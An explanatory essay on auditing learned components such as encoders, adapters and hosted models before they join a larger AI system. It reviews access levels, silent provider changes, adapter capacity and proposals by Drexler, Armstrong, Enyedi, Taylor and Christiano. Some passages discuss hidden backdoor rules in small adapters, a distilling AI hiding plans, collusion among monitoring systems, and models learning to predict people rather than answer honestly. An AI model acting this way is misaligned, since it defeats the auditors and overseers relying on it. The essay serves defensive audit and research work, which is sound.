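# Auditing and Approving Learned Components Before They Join an Advanced AI System

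## What is a learned component, and what does it mean to approve one in advance?

A learned component is a part of an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include language models and image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Most developers take some parts from elsewhere and join them to a larger AI system, called the host system. Whoever joins them is the integrator. ChatGPT is an example of a host system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as several models of different sizes combined with a chat interface, content processing and web access, whereas GPT-5 is a model. Developers have many parts to choose from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public site for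 sharing them, and traced long family trees of models that people had made by modifying other models.

A pre-integration audit examines a component before the integrator adds it and ends in approval, conditional approval or rejection. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that a reader can work out what a script or prompt template does from its contents, but a trained model's behaviour is in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it. The auditor has to find out what the model does by other means, and much depends on how its maker trained it and how the integrator plans to attach it.

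### How a component gets its behaviour

Most learned components are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculating units, each layer passing numbers to the next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and a large model has billions of them. For each example, a training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. No person chooses which features the middle layers detect. In an image network, the early layers tend to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to faces or whole objects. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input, which other components can then use.

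Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. It produces a base model that has broad abilities but is not specialised for any particular task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a broadly trained model that other people then adapt to many tasks. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task or body of data for another. The most direct method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further to change its pretrained weights for a new purpose. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images.

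Much pretraining uses no human labels, which are slow and expensive to produce. Instead, part of each example is hidden and the network is trained to predict it from the rest. *RadJEPA* (Khan, Husain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 839,364 chest X-rays from five public collections, without using any radiologists' reports. An encoder f encodes one region c of an X-ray, and a second network g uses the result to predict the representation of another region t, rather than its pixels. Training shrinks the distance between g(f(c)) and f′(t), where f′ is a slowly updated copy of f. The researchers then reuse the encoder, which turns an X-ray into numbers. It is awkward to test because it gives no diagnosis and answers no questions.

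An adapter changes a model by adding a small number of new weights and leaving the pretrained ones as they are. In the standard design, which *Preserve my Heritage* (2026) applies to detecting damage in cultural artifacts, the adapter multiplies a representation h of length D by a matrix A, which shortens it to a much smaller length d. It then applies a simple non-linear function ρ, returns the result to length D with a second matrix B, and adds it to the original, giving h + B·ρ(A·h). With D = 4,096 and d = 16, the two matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for one full D × D matrix. A teaching text, *Natural Language Processing* (2026), reports that methods of this family use less than one per cent of a model's parameters and achieve more than 95 per cent of the quality of full fine-tuning. People can therefore distribute an adapter as a small file, separately from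 the model it modifies.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads chest X-rays, drafts reports and answers doctors' questions. The hospital's software team is the integrator. An image encoder, trained without labels on scans from other hospitals, turns each X-ray into a representation. A general-purpose language model turns that representation and the doctor's question into text, with the help of an adapter that a medical software company trained on radiology reports. The assistant also has a memory of notes on past cases, which it searches before it answers and adds to every day.

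The example is invented, but similar systems exist. Khan and colleagues froze their encoder, joined it to the open language model Vicuna-7B through a small connecting network, and trained the connector and the language model to write the findings section of a report. They also replaced the original encoders in four existing image-and-language systems with their own. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) describes a similar assembly for CT scans. Its connector assumes nothing about the encoder's training, so in principle it could work with any encoder. With parts this interchangeable, a hospital could plausibly end up choosing between encoders whose makers it has never met.

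The memory differs from the other components because its contents are stored text, not weights. Its learned part is the network that turns each note into numbers so that the assistant can search by meaning. The whole memory is still part of the system to audit. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, include such databases because they influence what the system can do. Cesarano and Monperrus add that operators often update these stores continuously and independently of the model. An auditor therefore cannot examine everything the memory will contain after the audit.

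### Four ways of joining a component to a host

The least invasive way to integrate a component is to freeze it and use its representations. The integrator keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only the parts of the host that take its output, as in the X-ray work above. The same X-ray therefore yields the same representation before and after integration, at least on the same software and hardware. But an audit of the encoder doesn't show how the host will use that representation, because that depends on which features the host learns to rely on during training.

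Fine-tuning preserves much less of what the auditor saw. It may change every weight, leaving only the network's layout and the starting point for training. Integrators often have good reason to fine-tune anyway. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which fine-tuning worked better when the new task resembled the old one, and frozen weights worked better when the tasks differed.

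An adapter is somewhere between the two. The base model's weights stay unchanged, and removing the adapter restores the old behaviour. But while the adapter is in place, the behaviour is that of the pair, which quite possibly nobody has audited. In the hospital, approving the language model and the adapter separately would still leave the combination that answers the doctor unexamined. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an adapter also needs the exact version of the base model it was trained on, that loading it onto another version gives undefined behaviour, and that no standard tool enforces the match.

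Finally, the host may send requests to a provider's computers and receive answers, without the integrator ever holding the component. The integrator doesn't modify the component, but the provider can change anything behind its name, including the weights, standing instructions, filters and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that an audit of such a service attaches to a name and not to an identifiable system. They collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI under six model names over two months, keeping the prompt and settings fixed, and recorded the configuration code returned with each response. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot that users tend to treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes.

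That result is less damning than it looks, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and a switch of hardware might change the code while barely affecting the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tracked outputs instead. They queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities behind the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, and none in the 19 from OpenAI. Their threshold was strict, so they may have missed smaller changes. Silent changes seem to happen, though much more at some providers than at others. The two providers that replied to questions about the changes declined to give details.

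### The steps of an audit

"Pre-integration audit" is a label for a practice that people discuss under several names, not an established term. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them, uses the term "pre-adoption trust". Cesarano and Monperrus write of "release gating" and "admission-time verification", Sharkey and colleagues of "deployment audits", and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, of "pre-deployment" evaluation. These terms overlap but don't all mean the same thing. A deployment audit covers a whole system headed for users, while admission-time verification checks whether a part is what its maker says it is, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe to use.

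*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes audits from evaluation and verification. Evaluation means measuring or analysing properties, and verification means confirming a particular claim. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party provides assurance that claims are accurate or that a product or organisation meets a standard. The paper also holds that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has itself been audited. This is a simple argument for auditing components first, and AI safety researchers have proposed schemes for doing so.

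First, the hospital or the encoder's maker gives the auditor the component, a statement of its intended use, any existing records of its training, and a way to identify the exact component. For downloaded weights, a hash, which is a short code computed from the file, is enough. The auditor can use it to check that the file is the same one, but not to learn how the maker trained it. The auditor then examines the component against criteria that the parties should agree on beforehand, and decides whether to approve it. A conditional approval will often be more useful than an outright yes or no. For example, the auditor might approve this encoder only for frontal X-rays of adults and only with its weights frozen.

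At integration, the hospital has to install the same version the auditor approved. This can be difficult because engineers routinely quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which slightly changes its behaviour but not its name. The assembled assistant also needs its own tests, since parts that each pass can still fail together. The last step, re-examination, recurs for as long as the assistant is in use. A new adapter would require it, and a smaller edit might too. Sharkey and colleagues argue that rewriting the standing instructions that precede every user's question can change a system's capabilities enough to justify a repeat audit.

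### What the auditor gets to see

How much an examination can find depends partly on the examiner's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides that access into four main categories.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets; a search by trial for inputs that cause failures |
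| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as output probabilities | A search that uses those numbers as a guide |
| White-box | The weights and all internal calculations, with freedom to fine-tune | Computing which changes to an input cause failures; studying internal mechanisms; drawing out dormant abilities by further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a decision in development |

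White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access hides how a system divides into parts, so an auditor cannot, for example, study a model separately from the filter that screens its answers. An auditor may also ask for the earlier version of a component, to compare the two versions directly and concentrate on what changed. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to keep access to superseded models so that others can repeat their tests.

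In practice, outsiders get rather little access or time. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's own staff usually have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box and independent researchers black-box. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hospital's auditor can look at nearly everything if the hospital downloads an encoder with public weights and public training data, but may see only answers if the hospital rents the language model as a service.

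How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on what the audit is meant to find out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this by training small networks to act as auditors and varying what they were given. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the internals in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, but access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In detecting lies by language models, access to the first hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and further access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training. The audits were simulated and the classifiers were tiny, but the results suggest that a hospital would do well to decide what it wants an audit to find out before it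 negotiates access.

### False approval and false rejection

An auditor can approve a component that is unsafe for its intended use, or reject one that is safe. False approval puts patients at risk, while false rejection leaves the hospital without a useful tool or with a worse one. A stricter standard for approval reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Only better evidence reduces both. Charnock and colleagues argue on these grounds for giving evaluators more access and time, which could help them catch dangerous capabilities they would otherwise miss and avoid overstating the ones they find.

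In a hypothetical audit, suppliers submit 1,000 components, 50 of them unsafe. The audit catches 80 per cent of the unsafe components and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the safe ones. It approves 865 components, of which 10, or about 1.2 per cent, are unsafe, and rejects 135, of which 95 are safe. If 200 of the 1,000 were unsafe instead, the same audit would approve 760 components, of which 40, or more than 5 per cent, would be unsafe. The chance that an approved component is safe therefore depends on the share of submissions that are unsafe as well as on the auditor's skill, and nobody has a good estimate of that share for learned components.

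## Who has proposed auditing learned components before use, and how would it work?

Nobody knows what share of learned components is unsafe, so it would help to control how developers make them and rely less on examining them afterwards. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a version of this idea in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumed a hard case in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems, nobody understands their internals, people will use them anyway because the rewards are large, and no full solution to controlling them is ready. Later proposals would restrict what reaches a component, test whether it holds more than it should, or certify it for a public catalogue. By 2018, security researchers were also warning about systems built from untrusted pretrained parts.

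### An empty learner and a known syllabus

Drexler's first step separates the ability to learn from anything a system has learned already. An existing AI rewrites itself into the smallest system that can still pass a set of learning tests. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of a thing. In slightly simplified notation, the step is:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum length)) → distilled AI

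The first entry is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites, in this case itself. The tasks measure the rewritten system's performance after it has been taught, so the rewriting cannot remove the ability to learn. The length term penalizes everything else.

Distillation should mostly remove facts. A vocabulary takes up a lot of room and is easy to teach later, and infants learn a language without starting with any words. No system could work out the words of English or Chinese from general principles. The same goes for history, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expects a distilled learner to keep something closer to mathematics, logic and computer science. Specific plans for acting in the world also depend on facts about it, so distillation should tend to remove them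 too.

The next step is "knowledge metering", or controlling what the learner is taught. Teachers give copies of the nearly empty learner different curricula, perhaps one on proving theorems and another on aircraft design. Each copy can know only what was in its curriculum and what it can infer from that. Drexler therefore thinks the knowledge in a component can be auditable even if its internals stay opaque, because the auditor can examine the curriculum, which consists of ordinary documents and data, instead of the weights. A second round of distillation can then narrow the specialist further and remove its ability to learn.

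The specialist's operators start every task from the same saved state, so that it carries nothing over between tasks and stays as the auditor left it. Drexler also allows a looser policy, under which the system keeps its results in a compact standard form, such as theorems or circuit designs.

In the hospital example, metering works quite well for the image encoder. If its maker trained it from scratch only on public X-rays, the auditor can be confident that it learned no chemistry. This limit on what it might have learned is loose, though, because an X-ray carries information about a patient's age and sex as well as the lungs. Metering achieves almost nothing for the general-purpose language model, because that model was trained on so much of the internet that the list of things it might have learned is too long to be useful.

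Inference is the weak point Drexler stresses most. Its limits are sometimes clear, but he writes that for samples of everyday knowledge about the world, they may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". The word "minimum" is also a problem, because Drexler leaves open how to measure description length. He suggests that a description might call on a library of packaged, opaque algorithms, each of which would add only an index number to the description's length. A very short description could then point to a very large program that nobody has audited, so the auditor would have to approve the library first.

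The AI doing the distilling might hide something in the product, and Drexler has two replies to this objection. Developers could restart from an earlier saved state that showed no problems. And a capable distiller would replace needlessly complicated structures with fresh, compact ones, which would remove a hidden plan without anyone having to understand it. The second reply works only if the distiller is honestly trying to make the system smaller. Drexler states his underlying assumption that AI can improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can arrange for this by repeating the development under control. That is a large assumption, and the paper is a proposal with no supporting experiments. Developers have since mostly worked in the opposite order, giving a model as much knowledge as possible and narrowing it later.

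Narrow specialists aren't much use alone, so the last step combines them. Drexler describes an engineering system in which one program talks to the user and draws sketches, another turns the conversation into a formal specification, others generate and evaluate designs, and a curator keeps a catalogue of the good ones. But he warns of "the possibility of composing safe components to build risky systems", and says that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. This is because working out how to reach a goal is a matter of degree, and circuit design and strategic planning lie on the same continuum.

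### Control at the boundaries

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies the same measures to ordinary deep learning, with no need for an AI that rewrites itself. He assumes that networks will stay opaque and looks to control them at their boundaries, where information and computing resources go in and results come out.

The argument about information is the stronger half. If a kind of information is absent from everything a component receives, in training and in use, it will be absent from the component's outputs. This also holds for a chain of components, because a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code the components use to communicate. For example, if the hospital removes names from its X-rays, the encoder cannot reveal a name to the language model. But the hospital has to block every route a name could take, since a name might be printed in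 the corner of the image, or the language model might find it in the memory of past cases.

The other half concerns resources. Drexler argues that developers who optimise a component for one task and count the cost of computing will remove abilities that the task doesn't need, just as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers. He says that an efficient translation system, for example, will never plan a route for a vehicle. General-purpose language models can now do both with the same weights. Drexler could fairly answer that a system built only for translation would still be unable to plan routes. But the makers of general models deliberately pay for a wide range of abilities, and integrators use those models.

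Even for a narrow component, Drexler's argument rules out only unknown tasks that are "both costly and irrelevant" to its objectives. A tendency to give the wrong answer to one rare input might use almost no resources, so it could survive any amount of optimisation.

Two further measures make a component's activity easier to follow. If developers give a component access to a good outside tool, such as a model of physics, during training, it is less likely to develop its own version, and its use of the tool is visible. Operators can also watch which services a system requests. A system that organises food production should request information about ingredients and deliveries, and a request about making neurotoxins for delivery in food would be a reason to raise the alarm. Drexler adds that a second network can test whether an opaque representation contains a particular kind of information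 by trying to extract it.

He doesn't present any of this as necessary or sufficient, and he repeats that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He expects developers to learn from experience which designs cause surprises and to avoid them. Relying on experience seems reasonable for failures that are small and easy to notice, but much less so for failures that are large and hard to notice.

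### Testing whether a module holds too much

Both of Drexler's schemes depend on a component containing roughly what its role requires. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong, who discussed the idea with Drexler at the institute, published a list of ways to check this in the post *Intelligence modules*. He imagines an AI divided into labelled parts, with separate parts for motivation, estimating probabilities and understanding language. The danger is that a part does more than its label indicates. A language parser, which works out the structure and meaning of sentences, might be "a general intelligence plus a motivation to understand language". Tests of parsing would not expose this, because such a system would parse very well.

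Several of Armstrong's tests look for this kind of excess:

- The module should be as short as its purpose allows, and the relation between its inputs and outputs should be about as complicated as the task.
- It should be "distant" from other abilities, meaning that a small edit could not give it one. A general intelligence fails this test because someone only has to change its motivation.
- An AI with the opposite motivation, allowed to flip a limited number of bits, should not find the module a useful starting point.
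- The module should get worse at its job if the world were substantially different, but not if the same information arrived in a different form. A general intelligence would adapt to the new world.

Armstrong also considers a module that is fitted too closely to its neighbours, such as a parser that works perfectly but only inside one AI. He suggests adding noise to the data, altering the modules somewhat, and asking for statistical accuracy instead of perfection. If an AI is designing the modules, its developers might also have it plan for the modules to be joined to others from AIs with different motivations.

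These are suggestions, without thresholds or methods of measurement, and the post ends by asking readers for more. The first test, a limit on length, could favour the general learning ability that Armstrong wants to keep out of the parser. Drexler uses minimum length to produce a general learner, because general learning ability is compact and facts are bulky. Armstrong seems to be aware of this problem, since he asks for methods against overfitting that don't push modules towards general abilities.

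### How much a small file can hold

A learned component's length is easy to measure. Adapters are the smallest learned components in common use, yet one with 10 million weights of 16 bits each contains 160 million bits, or 20 megabytes. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 0.6 megabytes as plain text, so the adapter is as large as about 33 novels.

Training cannot fill all of that room. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix of the host. The experimenters trained adapters on larger and larger sets of data until the amount memorised stopped growing. Adapters on a small model held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight after the longest training, depending on which layers they modified, and less after shorter training. At the longest-training rates, 10 million weights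 would hold 2.5 to 4.3 megabytes, or about four to seven novels. This is a long extrapolation, because the adapters on the small model had fewer than 200,000 weights. However, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a similar figure of about 3.6 bits per weight for whole language models.

Even that probably understates what the adapter could reproduce. The host model has already learned English, so the adapter has to store only what the host can't predict. If this reduced the storage needed per character from eight bits to one, the total would go back up to between 33 and 57 novels. A limit of 10 million weights would exclude a large library, but not a list of patients, a set of dangerous instructions or a rule for misbehaving on a certain date.

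The dependence on the host also means that an auditor cannot infer an adapter's content from its size. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained adapters step by step and recorded the smallest file that kept at least 90 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning. They used the same three training datasets with each of seven frozen host models. The size required differed a good deal between hosts, and the dataset that needed the largest file with one host did not always need the largest with another.

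Their experiments also show that two nearly identical files can behave very differently. They compressed one adapter by two methods to about one bit per weight. The version whose weights were slightly closer to the original kept 3 per cent of the improvement on a test of school mathematics, and the other kept 86 per cent. In another experiment, they deliberately trained an adapter on questions paired with worked solutions to other questions. It reduced the host's score on the same test from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent, but after heavy compression the same adapter raised the score to 82.9 per cent. An integrator who compresses an approved adapter to save space may therefore end up with a component that performs much better or worse than the one the auditor examined.

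Size is an even poorer guide to how much a component changes its host. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in all, for a language model with more than seven billion weights. Each number sets the strength of a fixed random pattern, which acts along directions calculated from the host's weights. The model's score on the mathematics test rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Measured from a starting score of 88.2 per cent, which the paper takes from earlier work, the gain is under four points, but the average over six mathematics tests still rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. The adapter reached 91 per cent with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 83 per cent when trained on example solutions.

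Twenty-six bytes can hold hardly any mathematics, so most of the ability must have been in the host already. This makes limits on size less useful, but it suggests a way to apply Armstrong's distance test. An auditor could measure the smallest number of trained parameters needed to turn a component to a different use. For a general language model, 13 may sometimes be enough.

Small adapters have the advantage of giving an auditor less to inspect. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used the thinnest possible matrices in an adapter for a model of 32 billion weights. The adapter recovered 73 to 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tests. Its internal signals were about as easy to interpret as single neurons in the network, and they became active during recognisable kinds of reasoning. So a size limit might be worth having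 because it makes inspection easier, even though it excludes little.

### A catalogue of certified modules

Drexler and Armstrong were writing about AI systems that did not exist yet, whereas Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, starts from attacks on ordinary software. One attacker spent years winning the trust of the maintainers of XZ Utils, a compression library, and then added a hidden way into other people's computers. Nearly 30,000 packages in two versions of the Linux operating system depended on the library. Enyedi proposes a public catalogue of modules certified by human reviewers, from which both programmers and AI coding assistants would assemble their software. A module passes through four stages before it enters the catalogue. Enyedi designed these stages for code, and some apply to learned weights better than others.

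| Stage | For a software module | For learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Automated checks of origin and dependencies, and of whether a rebuild gives the same file | Checks of origin carry over; a rebuild would mean repeating the training |
| Security review | People read sensitive code and consider how someone could abuse the module | Carries over to the code that loads the weights, and to thinking about abuse |
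| Behavioural validation | Trial runs in an isolated environment, in representative configurations | Carries over, and has to do most of the work |
| Certification and release | An assurance level, with a machine-readable record of interface, origin and dependencies | The record carries over; promises about behaviour are only as good as the tests |

Intake is the easiest stage to transfer, and other researchers have designed versions of it for models. The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks a model's file format, digital signatures and origin records, scans it for unsafe code, and then allows, blocks or quarantines it. The scan is useful because a downloaded model often contains more than numbers. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) points out that the package may include program code, and that some file formats can run code when opened. It adds that some models are safe to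 inspect but unsafe to deploy.

Simple checks can catch real faults in learned components. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) applied two checks to public adapters before combining any: whether the adapter named exactly the right base model, and whether its weights were large enough to have any effect. Among the candidates for one Llama model, the checks flagged an adapter that did almost nothing and another trained for the previous version of the model. Two of the four adapters for a Mistral model were for the wrong version, and both would have passed the check on size. These checks can't establish that the remaining adapters are safe, but they take little effort and remove parts that could not have worked as described.

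Security review is the hardest kind of review to apply to learned components. Enyedi's reviewers look for suspicious dependencies, altered build scripts and code that waits before it acts. They can check the software around a model this way, but not its weights. A signature can't replace this review because it proves who released a file without showing what the file does. In the SolarWinds attack, which Enyedi also discusses, about 18,000 organisations downloaded a malicious update with a genuine signature.

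That leaves auditors relying mostly on behavioural validation. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how developers today run standard tests, hostile prompts and attempts by people to make the model misbehave before a release, and keep the results as evidence for the decision. They add that the choice of tests and pass marks is itself part of the software that someone has to manage. An auditor should therefore ask to see the tests and pass marks as well as the scores, because anyone who can lower a pass mark can approve a model without changing it.

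At the final stage, Enyedi wants each module to carry a contract that lists its permitted inputs, its outputs and the conditions that always hold. A maker can easily specify the image size an encoder accepts, but would find it much harder to specify that its representation will always preserve the signs of a small tumour. Enyedi would give higher assurance levels to modules with more formal analysis, and large networks may not reach those levels for some time.

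Enyedi lists the shortage of reviewers as an open problem, and it is severe for learned components. One reviewer working full-time would need more than 900 years to review the models that Laufer and colleagues analysed, even at one hour per model. A catalogue could realistically cover only a small selection, perhaps the base models from which many others were derived, and every modified version would need some further check.

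### Drexler's later view

In his more recent essays, Drexler relies less on approving individual parts. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that trust should come from how people organise a system, "not from guarantees that every component be reliable". *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an arrangement in which several AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among the plans, specialised systems carry out limited tasks, and further systems monitor the results. No single part has to be trustworthy as long as the parts do not collude. Drexler thinks collusion becomes difficult when the parts are numerous and diverse, communicate only through limited channels, and do not remember earlier rounds.

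Drexler has changed his emphasis more than his views. Most of that essay reprints a chapter of the 2019 report, and he traces the idea to a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. He still favours frozen models and learning that people can audit and filter.

Drexler's *Large Knowledge Models*, which he updated in July 2025, also proposes making knowledge auditable by keeping it in stores outside the model, with a source attached to each item. People could then add, correct or delete an item without retraining anything. The hospital's memory of past cases is a modest example. External stores are far more practical than distilling an empty learner. But Drexler wants them to hold numerical representations, which can express more than text, so an auditor might find it easier to trace an item's source than to read it. The language model that consults the stores would also still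 have a great deal of knowledge in its weights.

If Drexler is right that structure can make up for unreliable parts, the hospital could worry less about whether its language model is perfect and add a second model to check the first one's reports. But the second model would be of little use if it made the same mistakes, and Drexler lists shared histories among the conditions that make collusion easier. So many public models are derived from the same few earlier models that two products from different companies could easily be closely related. The hospital would still need an audit before connecting them, if only to find out where each came from and what they have in common.

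## When can tests show how a component will behave in use?

Records can show where a component came from, but an auditor mostly has to test it to find out how it behaves. The hospital will use the component on different inputs from those the auditor tests, so the tests are useful only if the two sets of inputs are related. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, described three situations. In the best one, the component affects the host only through behaviour that is easy to test. In the second, it also has important behaviour that can't easily be tested but resembles behaviour that can. In the third, the important behaviour resembles nothing testable.

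### Behaviour that is easy to test

One of Taylor's examples is a component that predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking about it for a short time. The host samples an answer from the component's predicted probabilities and uses it in place of the person's. Anyone who doubts a prediction can ask the person. Nobody will check every question this way, but Taylor considers it enough that any question could be checked.

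Taylor also gives a more exact criterion. Suppose there are ten candidate components, of which one is good and the other nine come with no guarantees. The behaviour is testable if developers can use some extra resources to get a component about as good as the good one. They can do this with predictors. Where all ten agree, their shared answer is also the good candidate's answer, so the host can use it. Where they disagree substantially, the developers ask the person and put less trust in the candidates that predicted badly. This works best if developers can keep asking after integration, because an auditor who has to finish beforehand doesn't know which disagreements will come up.

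Another example is a SAT solver, a program that looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", setting A and C to true works. Finding a solution to a formula with thousands of variables can be very hard, but checking one is quick, so the host can check each solution before using it.

Taylor adds that a correct solution can still affect the host badly. The formula above has other solutions, such as making A false and B true. If the host only checks whether a solution exists, any of them will do, but if it acts on the solution, the choice matters. If the hospital used a solver to draw up its staff rota, for example, the rota might satisfy every written rule and still put the least experienced doctors together every Saturday night. So the same solver can be easy to test in one host but not in another, and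 an auditor can't tell which without knowing how the host will use the solutions.

### Behaviour that is hard to test

Suppose the predictor also accepts a time limit. Testers can compare its predictions with the answers of real people who think for less than two weeks, but longer experiments would cost too much. But the host uses it to predict what a person would conclude after ten weeks. Taylor says this relies on transfer learning, because the component has to apply what it learned from short periods of thought to long ones. The hospital would be in a similar position if it had only two years of records on a new treatment and doctors asked the assistant how patients would be doing after ten years.

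Taylor doesn't think this is hopeless, since a component that does well on the testable cases may well do well on similar ones. The problem is worse when the cases that matter aren't similar to the testable ones. For example, developers might want an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI builds a model of the world, and the component is the concept "paperclip", which the developers look for inside that model. They can test the concept by using it to predict what pictures of paperclips look like. But the AI will use it to plan manufacturing with new technology, and accurate predictions of pictures don't show that the factories would produce paperclips rather than things that only look like paperclips in pictures.

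Taylor sees the same problem in learning human values from human behaviour, because a model could predict what people do and still be wrong about what they value. Taylor would want such a component to be testable at least in principle, so that its important behaviour resembled behaviour that can be tested.

### Christiano's objection to relying on transfer

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that resemblance is enough. In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, he considers training a network to judge whether logical statements are true. Developers can train it only on statements simple enough for them to settle, but would then have to trust it on statements too complex for them to settle. Christiano is sceptical about relying on networks to generalize in a domain where it is "impossible to even tell whether they are generalizing correctly".

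His doubt depends on what the network has to learn. He finds it plausible that a network could learn multiplication from small numbers and then multiply large ones correctly. But judging logical statements draws on a wide range of abilities, and he would not be surprised if many networks did well on easy statements and behaved pathologically on very hard ones. He allowed that controlling AI might require assumptions about transfer, but he had not given up on avoiding them.

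As one alternative, Christiano sketches a check on whether answers fit together, which a tester can do without knowing the right answers. The probability of a statement φ should equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ", for any other statement ψ. If the hospital's assistant gives 60 per cent to a tumour, 20 per cent to a tumour with a fever and 30 per cent to a tumour without one, at least one of these numbers is wrong, though numbers that add up could also be wrong. Christiano would train a second network to find such inconsistencies and penalise the first network for them. But there will always be more inconsistencies to find, so the first network becomes consistent only on the kinds of question the second one tends to test. Christiano knows of no principled way to keep those questions relevant, and considers the scheme useless without one.

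A later post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes one way that good behavior in tests can fail to transfer to use. Developers train an AI to answer questions that people can answer reliably. The AI might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person would say. Both policies do well in training, but they give different answers to questions that no person could have answered. Predicting people might even score better, because it reproduces their mistakes, and it might be easier to learn if the AI already has to predict people for other reasons. If so, more tests on the answerable questions would not help the auditor much, because the two policies give nearly the same answers to all of them.

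Christiano's impression from seven years of conversations was that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect to find a way to make sufficiently capable models generalise as intended. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* discusses an experiment that would test this. People who know only English would train a bilingual model to answer questions about the grammar and literal meaning of French texts, then check whether it also answered truthfully about their tone. One commenter on the post put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent, but thought there would still be another reason for optimism. AI systems can help people check difficult questions, for example by breaking them into smaller ones, so there may be few important questions that people can never check.

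Christiano agreed that a negative result would not count against this hope. He usually shares it, but thinks such help is inadequate in some cases. He also expects a realistic approach to use transfer where there is reason to think it works, and then use the results to check other things. He thinks translating a model's internal vocabulary into English is a better candidate for transfer than making decisions, because the intended behaviour is the same throughout. The discussion is about a proposed experiment, so it doesn't settle who is right, but it suggests that an auditor who approves a component for uses that can't be tested should be able to give a reason to expect its behaviour to carry over to them.

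### What a clean run of tests establishes

An auditor can run only so many tests, even for behaviour that is easy to test. Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the auditor can set an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence by finding the value for which this probability is 5 per cent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n. Cook (2010) explains the rule with this calculation in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because it hasn't gone wrong yet.

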